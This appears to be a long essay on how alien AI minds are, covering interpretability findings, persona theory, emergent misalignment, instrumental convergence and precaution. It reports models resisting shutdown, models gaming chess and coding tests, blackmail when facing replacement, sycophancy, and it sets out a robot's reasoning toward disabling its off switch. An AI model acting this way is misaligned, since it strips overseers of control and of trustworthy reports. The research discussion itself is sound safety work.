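A model can have human concepts without using them as people do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Children learn to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but the model used a different method that ran along parallel paths.

One path estimated the sum of 36 and 59 by combining something like "about 36" with "about 60" to get a total near 92. Another path used only the final digits, like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

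The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method in many human explanations of arithmetic. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from those explanations, and had learned to do addition separately, by whatever internal steps improved its predictions.

The two paths are a clear example of unfamiliar workings behind familiar behaviour. The model's false explanation is less alien than it looks, though, because people also give plausible accounts of processes they can't observe in themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. People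 also use a slow version of the model's method when they check a restaurant bill by rounding the prices and glancing at the last digits.

The example also has technical limits. To trace the steps, Lindsey and colleagues used a more readable network that approximates the original, then checked their account by intervening on the original model. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small model from 2024, and it answered without writing out any reasoning. Still, this one case shows that a model's description of its own method can be fluent and reasonable but wrong. Such an error would matter far more if someone were asking why a model had deleted a file than it does in arithmetic.

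### Distinctions without a human concept

The two paths are unfamiliar, but anyone can understand them once somebody points them out. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility of something stranger, a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. They call it a xeno-representation.

The evidence that present AI systems resemble human minds may be skewed by how researchers collect it. Researchers who look inside a model usually start with a human concept. For example, they collect true and false sentences and search for a pattern in the model's activations that separates them. Such methods can find little that the researcher couldn't already name. Even when researchers use methods that start without labels, they tend to count a pattern as a success only if someone can label it afterwards. The many human concepts found in language models are therefore a biased sample, and weak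 evidence about what else the models contain.

Their formal argument concerns how many other properties a network's internal states could have. They count every subset of the states possible at a given point in the computation as a property, which the states in that subset have and the others lack. One could put all finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, in a single list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. But if there are infinitely many states, a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that no such list can cover every subset, so some properties have no finite description.

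Real networks have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If there are *N* states, there are 2^*N* properties, and in principle one could describe each property by listing the states that have it, but in practice there are far too many. Even 300 states have about 2 × 10^90 properties, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a language model has vastly more than 300 states.

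The proof is valid but establishes very little about models, because it works just as well for a pendulum. In the usual mathematical description, a pendulum can hang at infinitely many angles, so some sets of angles can't be finitely described, but it doesn't follow that pendulums have ideas beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues accept the point. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in what the model computes. Nearly all of the properties in the proof are arbitrary sets of states that do neither.

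The closest thing to a real example comes from image classifiers, not language models. An attacker can alter a photo of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier will label it a cat. Critics took this as proof that classifiers had never grasped what a cat is, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, tested another explanation, that the alterations contain patterns that really do go with cats. The researchers altered many pictures in this way and gave each one the wrong label it was altered to produce, so people would see dogs labelled as cats. A new classifier trained only on these pictures could recognise ordinary cats far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained such patterns. People don't see these patterns and have no everyday words for them, but a mathematician might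 well be able to describe them, so the case falls short of a xeno-representation.

To find stronger cases in language models, Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first look for an internal pattern that recurs across many contexts. The researchers would then change the pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes in a specific and repeatable way, compared with equally large random changes. They would try to label the pattern only after these two steps. A candidate is a pattern that passes both steps but is hard to label. In one of their imagined examples, a pattern responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

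The proposal's third step is its weakest. Researchers may fail to label a pattern because no human concept fits it, or because they haven't thought hard enough. People also invent concepts. Nobody had the concept of entropy in 1750, but physics students now learn it in a few weeks. So even if people lack a concept for some pattern today, they may have one in five years, and it would be extremely hard to show that they could never form one.

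### Character

When someone asks a chatbot for help with an awkward email to a landlord, the reply reads as if a considerate, well-read person had written it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model learns to predict text by a great many speakers. Working out what sort of person is talking helps it predict the next line of a quarrel in a novel or the next post in a forum thread, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. On this account, later training selects one of these characters and refines it.

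If this is right, people can understand the assistant in roughly psychological terms, because its beliefs, dispositions and apparent goals belong to a character that the model assembled from human material. Training that went wrong would turn the assistant into a worse character, and people already know a fair amount about how bad characters think and behave.

The rival account is called "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet cartoons show wearing a smiley-face mask. On this view, the underlying network is itself an agent and plays the human-like assistant as an actor plays a part. Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat this as one extreme in a range of possibilities, and suggest that such an agent's psychology could be "alien or inscrutable" (quoted by Pierucci and colleagues).

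A kindly assistant would give a polite answer to a question about a landlord, but so would an unknown agent that had learned to give the answers people reward. Telling the two accounts apart requires observing what happens when training pushes the character in an unusual direction.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was lower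 on wider sets of questions, and the effect was weaker in the open models the researchers tried.

In the control experiments, a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a copy trained on the insecure code when the user in the examples explained that he needed vulnerable code for a computer security class. The code was just as bad as in the original examples, so the change came from the assistant quietly harming a user who trusted it, not from bad code alone.

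Defenders of the persona selection model cite this result as support because it is what they would expect. Someone who reads 6,000 exchanges in which a programmer sabotages his clients will conclude that he is malicious and expect him to be nasty about other things too. The model seems to have made a similar inference about the character it was playing. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found supporting evidence inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they identified a pattern of activations, which they call a toxic persona, that largely controlled the effect. They restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

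People who think of the assistant as a mask also cite the result as support for their view. They argue that its good character can't have gone very deep if a modest amount of narrow training could turn a helpful assistant into one that talked about enslaving humanity. No human programmer would start wanting to rule the world after picking up sloppy habits at work. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

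The controls favour the persona explanation of what happened inside the model, since an alien agent behind a mask would have no obvious reason to care whether the user was teaching a class. But a villainous persona of human origin would still be dangerous with access to someone's servers. The experts' surprise is evidence that people can't yet predict which character a given piece of training will select, even if all the available characters are familiar. This opacity would remain a problem even if AI systems turned out to be only slightly alien.

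Pachocki objects that good conduct learned from human writing may not survive hard optimisation, and this objection applies even to a thoroughly human-like character. The persona selection model mainly describes systems whose later training is fairly light compared with their training on human text, so it could become less accurate as developers put more effort into training by reward.

There is a small precedent for this in language. Pierucci and colleagues report on programs that had learned to communicate in human language and were then rewarded only for success at a shared task. Their language drifted away from ordinary usage while remaining useful to the programs, unless researchers added constraints to prevent it. Those programs were far simpler than present models, and a change of wording is not a change of values. Still, the experiment shows that a system that starts out humanlike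 won't necessarily stay that way when its reward depends on something else, and that developers may be able to prevent the drift if they try.

### Which differences are established

The best-established differences are in abilities and methods. Language models have a profile of strengths and weaknesses that no person has, and at least one does simple sums by a method it can't accurately report. This profile changes quickly, so lists of what machines can't do are often soon out of date. To find out how general an improvement is, researchers need new kinds of test that nobody could have trained for. They also need to compare how well success on one test predicts success on another in people and in models. If those correlations became as strong in models as in people, the models' abilities would be less strange, even if their scores remained very uneven.

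Models may use concepts no human could have, but this is a conjecture, and nobody has produced a convincing example yet. To test it, researchers could choose a pattern that clearly affects a model's behaviour but has no good label, show volunteers thousands of cases in which it is active or inactive, and see whether they learn to predict new ones. If they do, people can grasp the pattern even without a name for it. If another model learns to predict it and people still can't after long practice, the conjecture becomes much more plausible.

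The hidden agent is also a conjecture. If it exists, some aim should persist when the character changes. Researchers could have one model play a saint, a bored teenager and a pirate, and look for a preference that appears in all three and makes sense for none of them. They would also have to rule out that the preference came from the ordinary assistant character, which complicates the experiment. Pachocki's worry is easier to study, at least for a company that keeps copies of a model from different stages of its training. The company could repeat the insecure-code experiment on each copy, with the classroom version as a control. If the difference in results between malicious and innocent code shrank as training by reward continued, the human-like character would explain less and less of the model's behavior.

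## Would a mind without organic drives be safer or more dangerous?

Hunger, fear of death and the wish for status explain much of what people do, including much of the harm they do to each other. If machine minds lack these drives, that may matter more for safety than any difference in abilities or concepts. Some writers conclude that such a mind would have no reason to hurt anyone. Others answer that it might also lack the pity and the sense of having enough that evolution gave people, and that it could seek survival and power as means to a harmless end.

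### Why it might be safer

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, taken from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says the fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. He compares it to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans combine reasoning with a wish to beat rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

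The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

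These examples are good evidence that intelligence doesn't come with a drive to dominate, but much weaker evidence that intelligent agents without that drive are harmless. People who clear forest to plant oil palms have nothing against orangutans and no wish to rule them, but they still destroy the orangutans' habitat.

Pinker also dismisses the worry that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam would flood a town to do it. He says that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so a brilliant system wouldn't make such a stupid mistake. But his own distinction between intelligence and motivation counts against this reply, because a system could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con man understands what his victim wants without sharing the desire.

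The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. His *What Does AI Want?* (2026) distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are fixed drives tied to a sense of self, from those of software, which are narrow targets that depend on context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, he adds that one AI "system" may be dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity behind them.

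Boudry applies this distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else spreads its genes if the trick works. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable by fooling people, so he regards its deception as mere appearance, like a chatbot's declaration of love. He concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough, because a model can copy deceptive humans. That is a large concession about safety, since people could still lose money or control to a system that has no interests of its own.

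Some goals also fit neither of his two kinds. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its online shop running for a year. This isn't a fixed drive, since the company can change the instruction, but it isn't narrow either, because the agent may have to deal with suppliers, outages, angry customers and a plan to replace it.

### Why it might be more dangerous

Pinker infers that a brilliant machine need not be a conqueror. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from almost the same premise and reaches a darker conclusion, that such a machine need not be kind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay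 or calculating ever more digits of pi.

The orthogonality thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system can't hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely or easy to build each one is. Bostrom also thought a mind with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This now looks doubtful for language models. Training on human text produces something that at least resembles a broad mixture of human dispositions, and nobody knows how to train a similarly capable model to care only about sand.

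Evolution made people fight over status, but it also made them care for children and allies, so a mind without organic drives may also lack pity. Bostrom points out that an intelligent alien from a social species might have in-group loyalty, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is slightly misleading, since human sociopaths get bored and enjoy winning, but it fits in that the robot doesn't act out of hatred. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that nearly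 all serious accounts attribute the danger to indifference and reject the malevolent robots of films.

Organic drives often switch off once they are satisfied. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner doesn't usually want another one. Bostrom's counterexample is a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check its checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine will keep going as long as there is no penalty for checking and it has nothing better to do. A designer could prevent this particular disaster by adding a small penalty for effort. Tiredness and boredom limit effort in people, but a designer has to remember to build a similar limit into a machine.

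### Why it might be harder to predict

Drives also give people ways to influence each other. Employers offer money, courts threaten prison, and friends can make someone ashamed. A threat of deletion may have no effect on a system that doesn't care whether it exists, and a promotion won't secure its loyalty. But it also won't resent someone else's promotion. The absence of organic drives removes some reasons to trust a mind and some reasons to fear it, and it is hard to tell which matter more.

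Bostrom lists three other bases for prediction. If designers succeed in giving a machine a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If the machine is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Otherwise, we may still be able to predict that it will pursue aims that are useful for almost any goal. With language models, the first basis is weak because developers train dispositions they can't reliably inspect. The second applies only loosely because training on human writing is very different from copying a brain. Prediction therefore depends mostly on the third, and Bostrom warns that we could predict a superintelligence's aims without predicting its actions, since it might acquire resources by a method nobody had thought of.

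### From a cup of coffee to self-preservation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the same logic applied to chess. The logic is simple, but it relies on more assumptions than it seems to.

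Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch a coffee from the café across the road. The robot scores each possible future 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

1. The robot keeps aiming at the coffee until it arrives. This assumes a lasting goal.
2. It predicts where each possible action would lead and chooses the one with the highest expected score. This assumes planning.
3. Its picture of the world includes itself. It represents that the coffee won't come unless this robot carries it, and that a press of its off switch would stop it. This assumes knowledge of itself.
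4. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the switch on the way, and a 95 per cent chance of success if nobody does. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.
5. Disabling the switch would raise the score to 0.95. This assumes that the robot is able to disable it, and that nothing else it cares about counts against doing so.
6. So it disables the switch.

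The robot has acquired self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning that it protects itself because doing so helps it reach another goal, not because it fears death. Similar reasoning would give it grounds to carry a spare battery, take extra money in case the price has gone up, and stop anyone from reprogramming it to fetch tea.

The argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no lasting goal to protect. A robot sent to fetch coffee gains almost nothing by staying on if a second robot would fetch it anyway. Bostrom makes the related point that software can copy itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular copy, though it still has reason to preserve its goal.

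*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, disputes the third assumption. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search through board positions. More computing power would help the program find better moves, but it couldn't find the move "disable the off switch", because chess has no such move. The post concedes that a program whose options extended beyond the board might well find the tactics that Omohundro describes.

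This is a good reply for the chess programs of 2008. But a modern AI agent can run commands on a computer and often use the internet. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they report that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes altered the record of the game instead of playing better chess. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. That looks like an instrumental goal, though it concerned the score rather than survival.

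Designers can perhaps do the most at the fifth step. Suppose the robot's score also falls by 0.1 if it tampers with the switch. Tampering would otherwise gain it only 0.095, so it leaves the switch alone. LeCun has said that only a very foolish designer would leave out such safeguards, and that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. But the safeguard has to be strong enough in every situation the robot will meet. If the chance of someone pressing the switch rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the gain from tampering rises to 0.475, and a penalty of 0.1 is no longer enough.

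A robot can even have a reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues consider a robot that isn't sure what its user wants. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the coffee would be worth 10 to him, and a 40 per cent chance that his heart condition makes it worth −10. Fetching the coffee regardless has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot sets off but lets the user stop it, and he knows whether his heart condition makes the coffee harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by deferring to him. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of what he wants, or decides that he is a poor judge of it.

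Bostrom himself dislikes calling instrumental goals "drives", noting that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee no longer has a reason to guard its off switch once it has delivered the coffee, whereas an animal still fears death after it has eaten. This is reassuring for short tasks, but less so for an agent that always has another task to complete.

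### Does almost any goal lead to power?

Bostrom generalises the coffee argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims that some aims, such as self-preservation, better technology and more resources, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to find out how much of the thesis follows from rational choice alone.

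Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy case, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a corridor with three rooms and stay in any of them for good. If the four endings are scored at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that plans perfectly enters the corridor three times out of four. With 99 rooms, it does so 99 times out of 100. They proved a general version for environments with certain symmetries. In these environments, the best policy keeps more options open for most ways of assigning reward, and being switched off usually closes those options.

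The theorem describes perfect planners with randomly assigned rewards, but developers don't build perfect planners or assign rewards at random. It therefore has the same weakness as the counting argument from mind space. Turner himself later warned against treating theorems about optimal policies as predictions about trained systems.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also begins with random desires, but finds less convergence. If an agent makes a single choice between outcomes it can foresee, random desires are no more likely to favour one option than another. In wider classes of decision, Gallow finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose actions that give it more choices later. The last tendency agrees with Turner's result. But he finds no general bias towards the agent gathering resources or improving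 itself, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

Critics can answer that comparing plans one at a time can understate convergence. Suppose 90 of Sia's 100 possible plans begin with raising money. If her desires are random, each of those 90 is no more likely to beat a given plan from the other ten than to lose to it. But there is a 90 per cent chance that her best plan begins with raising money. How much convergence someone finds therefore depends partly on whether they compare individual plans or kinds of plan.

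In a forum discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admits that the way he spreads probability over Sia's desires is the part of his argument to object to, and reasonably asks his critics what they would use instead. The right choice is presumably whatever distribution training produces, but nobody knows what that is.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts how much we can predict from it, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. A billion dollars is more useful than a famous name for building a railway, but perhaps less useful for starting a religion. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of near-total power, since control over almost everything serves almost any goal.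 If Tarsney is right, the claim applies better to a future superintelligence than to a present system looking for bugs in someone's code.

An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve a goal. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to succeed with the claim that the agent will pursue them. Building on this distinction, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. A surgeon could work more hours if she abandoned her children, but hardly any surgeon does. To predict catastrophe, a proponent has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences of seeking power that they would completely disempower humanity to get it.

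Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), offer nation-states as an example. States seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps partly because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Even a modest concern for people might restrain an AI system in the same way. This again raises the question of pity, and of what values training produces, which no theorem about random goals can answer.

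In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute one of the supposed instrumental goals, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If at noon a robot stops wanting to get coffee, it isn't failing to pursue its goal at one o'clock, because it no longer has that goal. This is a good point about what counts as irrational, but it seems less reassuring as a prediction of what machines will do. At eleven, a robot that plans ahead can still foresee that a change of goal at noon would prevent the coffee from arriving, and lock the programmer out to stop the change.

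### What happens when someone tries to switch a model off

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish at Palisade Research tested whether current models would interfere with their own shutdown. They gave each model a series of easy maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would soon shut down, which would leave some problems unsolved. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with it.

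In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still tampered in 7 of 100. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered. Rates varied greatly between models, and the highest was 97 per cent, despite an instruction not to interfere.

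Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which mattered more. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the ones they tested stopped resisting.

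Palisade then tried its own clearer instructions. Resistance fell, but some models, including o3 and Grok 4, still tampered. Ambiguity in the instructions therefore explains a large part of the result, but probably not all of it.

The ambiguity explanation is strong evidence against a fear of death, which wouldn't disappear after one clear sentence about priorities. But it fits the coffee argument quite well, because a model that tampers with a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing roughly what Russell's robot does. Fortunately, developers in these tests could often outweigh the instrumental goal just by telling the model what they wanted.

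Another of Palisade's findings fits the coffee argument less well. Models resisted shutdown more often when the researchers told them that they would never run again afterwards. This should make no difference to an agent that only wants to finish some maths problems, because a temporary shutdown also interrupts the work. A human would care a great deal, and so do many fictional robots. The extra resistance may therefore come from imitating them, though the warning might also have made some models treat it as a dramatic puzzle.

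These results come from artificial tests with trivial tasks, and newer models may behave differently. The experiments show that a system can resist shutdown without any evolved wish to live, but we can't infer from them how often a system would do so in ordinary work, or how far it would go if the stakes were high.

### How drives could arise without biology

Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of people who are afraid, jealous or ambitious. Under the persona selection model, later training selects a human-like character, which may have some of the same fears and ambitions.

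Researchers at Anthropic found evidence for something like this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and used the stories to find a pattern of the model's activations for each emotion. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern while the model worked, it more often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it faced replacement, and more often cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made both less common.

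The patterns therefore help cause the behaviour, but this isn't evidence that Claude feels desperate. They also seem much shorter-lived than an organic drive, following whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whereas a hungry animal stays hungry until it eats. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a machine will stay calm under pressure because it has no adrenal glands, since a system without organic drives can have something that partly serves the same function.

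Selection could also produce such drives. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some spread more than others, and successors inherit features from those that spread. Competition between companies would then tend to favour systems that are good at keeping themselves in use and gaining influence, whatever their makers intended.

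Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have made dogs meeker by keeping the puppies of gentle, obedient dogs and preventing many aggressive ones from reproducing. The traits that selection favors depend on who controls reproduction and what they want. Present AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to train, copy and retire. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

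Breeding can go wrong even while people stay in charge. Boudry and Friederich joke that cocker spaniels' genes "manipulate" breeders by producing irresistibly cute dogs. Something a little like this has already happened with chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it overly flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. That August it removed the model from ChatGPT, then quickly brought it back for paying customers after attached users protested. GPT-4o needed no survival instinct for this, only a trait that made people want to keep it. Enough rounds of such selection could make that trait much stronger without anybody choosing it.

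In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are more worried than Boudry about how easily the first could turn into the second. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They also point out that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

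Boudry answers that dog breeders, like wheat farmers, succeeded without knowing genetics. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what its developers are selecting for and behave accordingly, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility, and object that only an already selfish system would hide its motives in order to survive. The coffee argument doesn't depend on selfishness, though, because a system could also hide an unselfish goal to stop its developers from changing it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so their case against selfish drives doesn't address this kind of deception.

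The two sides are closer on policy. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

### Which motives to build in

If drives can arise without biology, developers may want to choose them or to build systems without goals. Three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, favour quite different designs.

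Geoffrey Hinton proposed at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts. He expects any capable AI agent to acquire two instrumental goals, staying alive and gaining more control, and doesn't think people can keep a much more intelligent system submissive. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. His proposal assumes that drives are powerful enough to restrain instrumental goals, and that developers can create such a drive without evolution. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. Copying maternal care exactly would also cause problems, since mothers put their own children first and overrule them when they try to do something dangerous.

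LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simpler version of his own idea. In LeCun's design, which he calls objective-driven AI, a system could act only by finding a plan that fulfils the objective people have given it and respects built-in guardrails. These would include obedience to humans and empathy, along with simpler rules such as not running people over. He compares them to animal instincts. His case for safety therefore depends on designed guardrails as well as the absence of dangerous drives, which is more than the 2019 article might suggest. He assumes that dangerous drives won't appear unless someone puts them in, and that designers can specify good ones precisely enough that a planner won't find a way around them. The coffee robot's penalty of 0.1 illustrates how the second assumption could fail.

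In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and answer questions with a probability, but would not act or try to bring anything about. In the coffee example, it would estimate the chance that the coffee arrives without having a goal that it should. The proposal applies Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation to the design of AI. It assumes that developers can train a highly capable predictor without also producing hidden goals, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of ability.

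It also assumes that people will be content with answers. A company could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to increase its profits, carry out the answer automatically, and ask again a second later. The combined system would have a lasting goal and be able to plan, even though the predictor had no goals or drives. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the predictor to guard against agents of this kind. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. People would still have to choose the threshold and make sure that the agent couldn't disable this check.

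## Is unfamiliarity by itself a reason for caution?

Even if machine minds are new, it isn't obvious that anyone should be careful about building them. A new kind of mind might design a plague, but it might also design the vaccine that stops one. If the possibility of disaster is a reason to wait, the possibility of great benefit looks like an equally strong reason to hurry.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this kind of objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Under the weak version of the principle, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Sunstein does not object to this version.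 People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He rejects the strong version, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. A government that demands years of trials for each new medicine protects some patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. If it bans nuclear power for fear of an accident, the country will probably burn more coal. People think the principle gives them an answer because they look at only some of the risks. Sunstein adds that unfamiliar risks worry people far more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger.

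A feeling of alarm about strange new minds is weak evidence that they are dangerous. This doesn't refute the argument from unfamiliarity, because people can fear the right thing for a poor reason. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. This is hard for machine minds, because nobody knows how often systems of a new kind go wrong. People therefore need some way to decide which possibilities deserve weight before they have good numbers.

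### When a mere possibility counts

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) faced the same problem with nanotechnology in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. Critics feared tiny machines that would copy themselves and replace humanity, enthusiasts promised cures for major diseases, and nobody could put a meaningful probability on either. Hansson calls inferring "we shouldn't do it" from "this could happen" a mere possibility argument. He thinks some of these arguments are good.

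Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. It would be much less reasonable to stop research on tiny drug carriers merely because they might prove toxic after years of use, since they might also treat diseases better than existing medicines. The difference seems to be that the visitor gives up nothing of value by putting the pistol down. Even an unsupported possibility of disaster can justify a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing.

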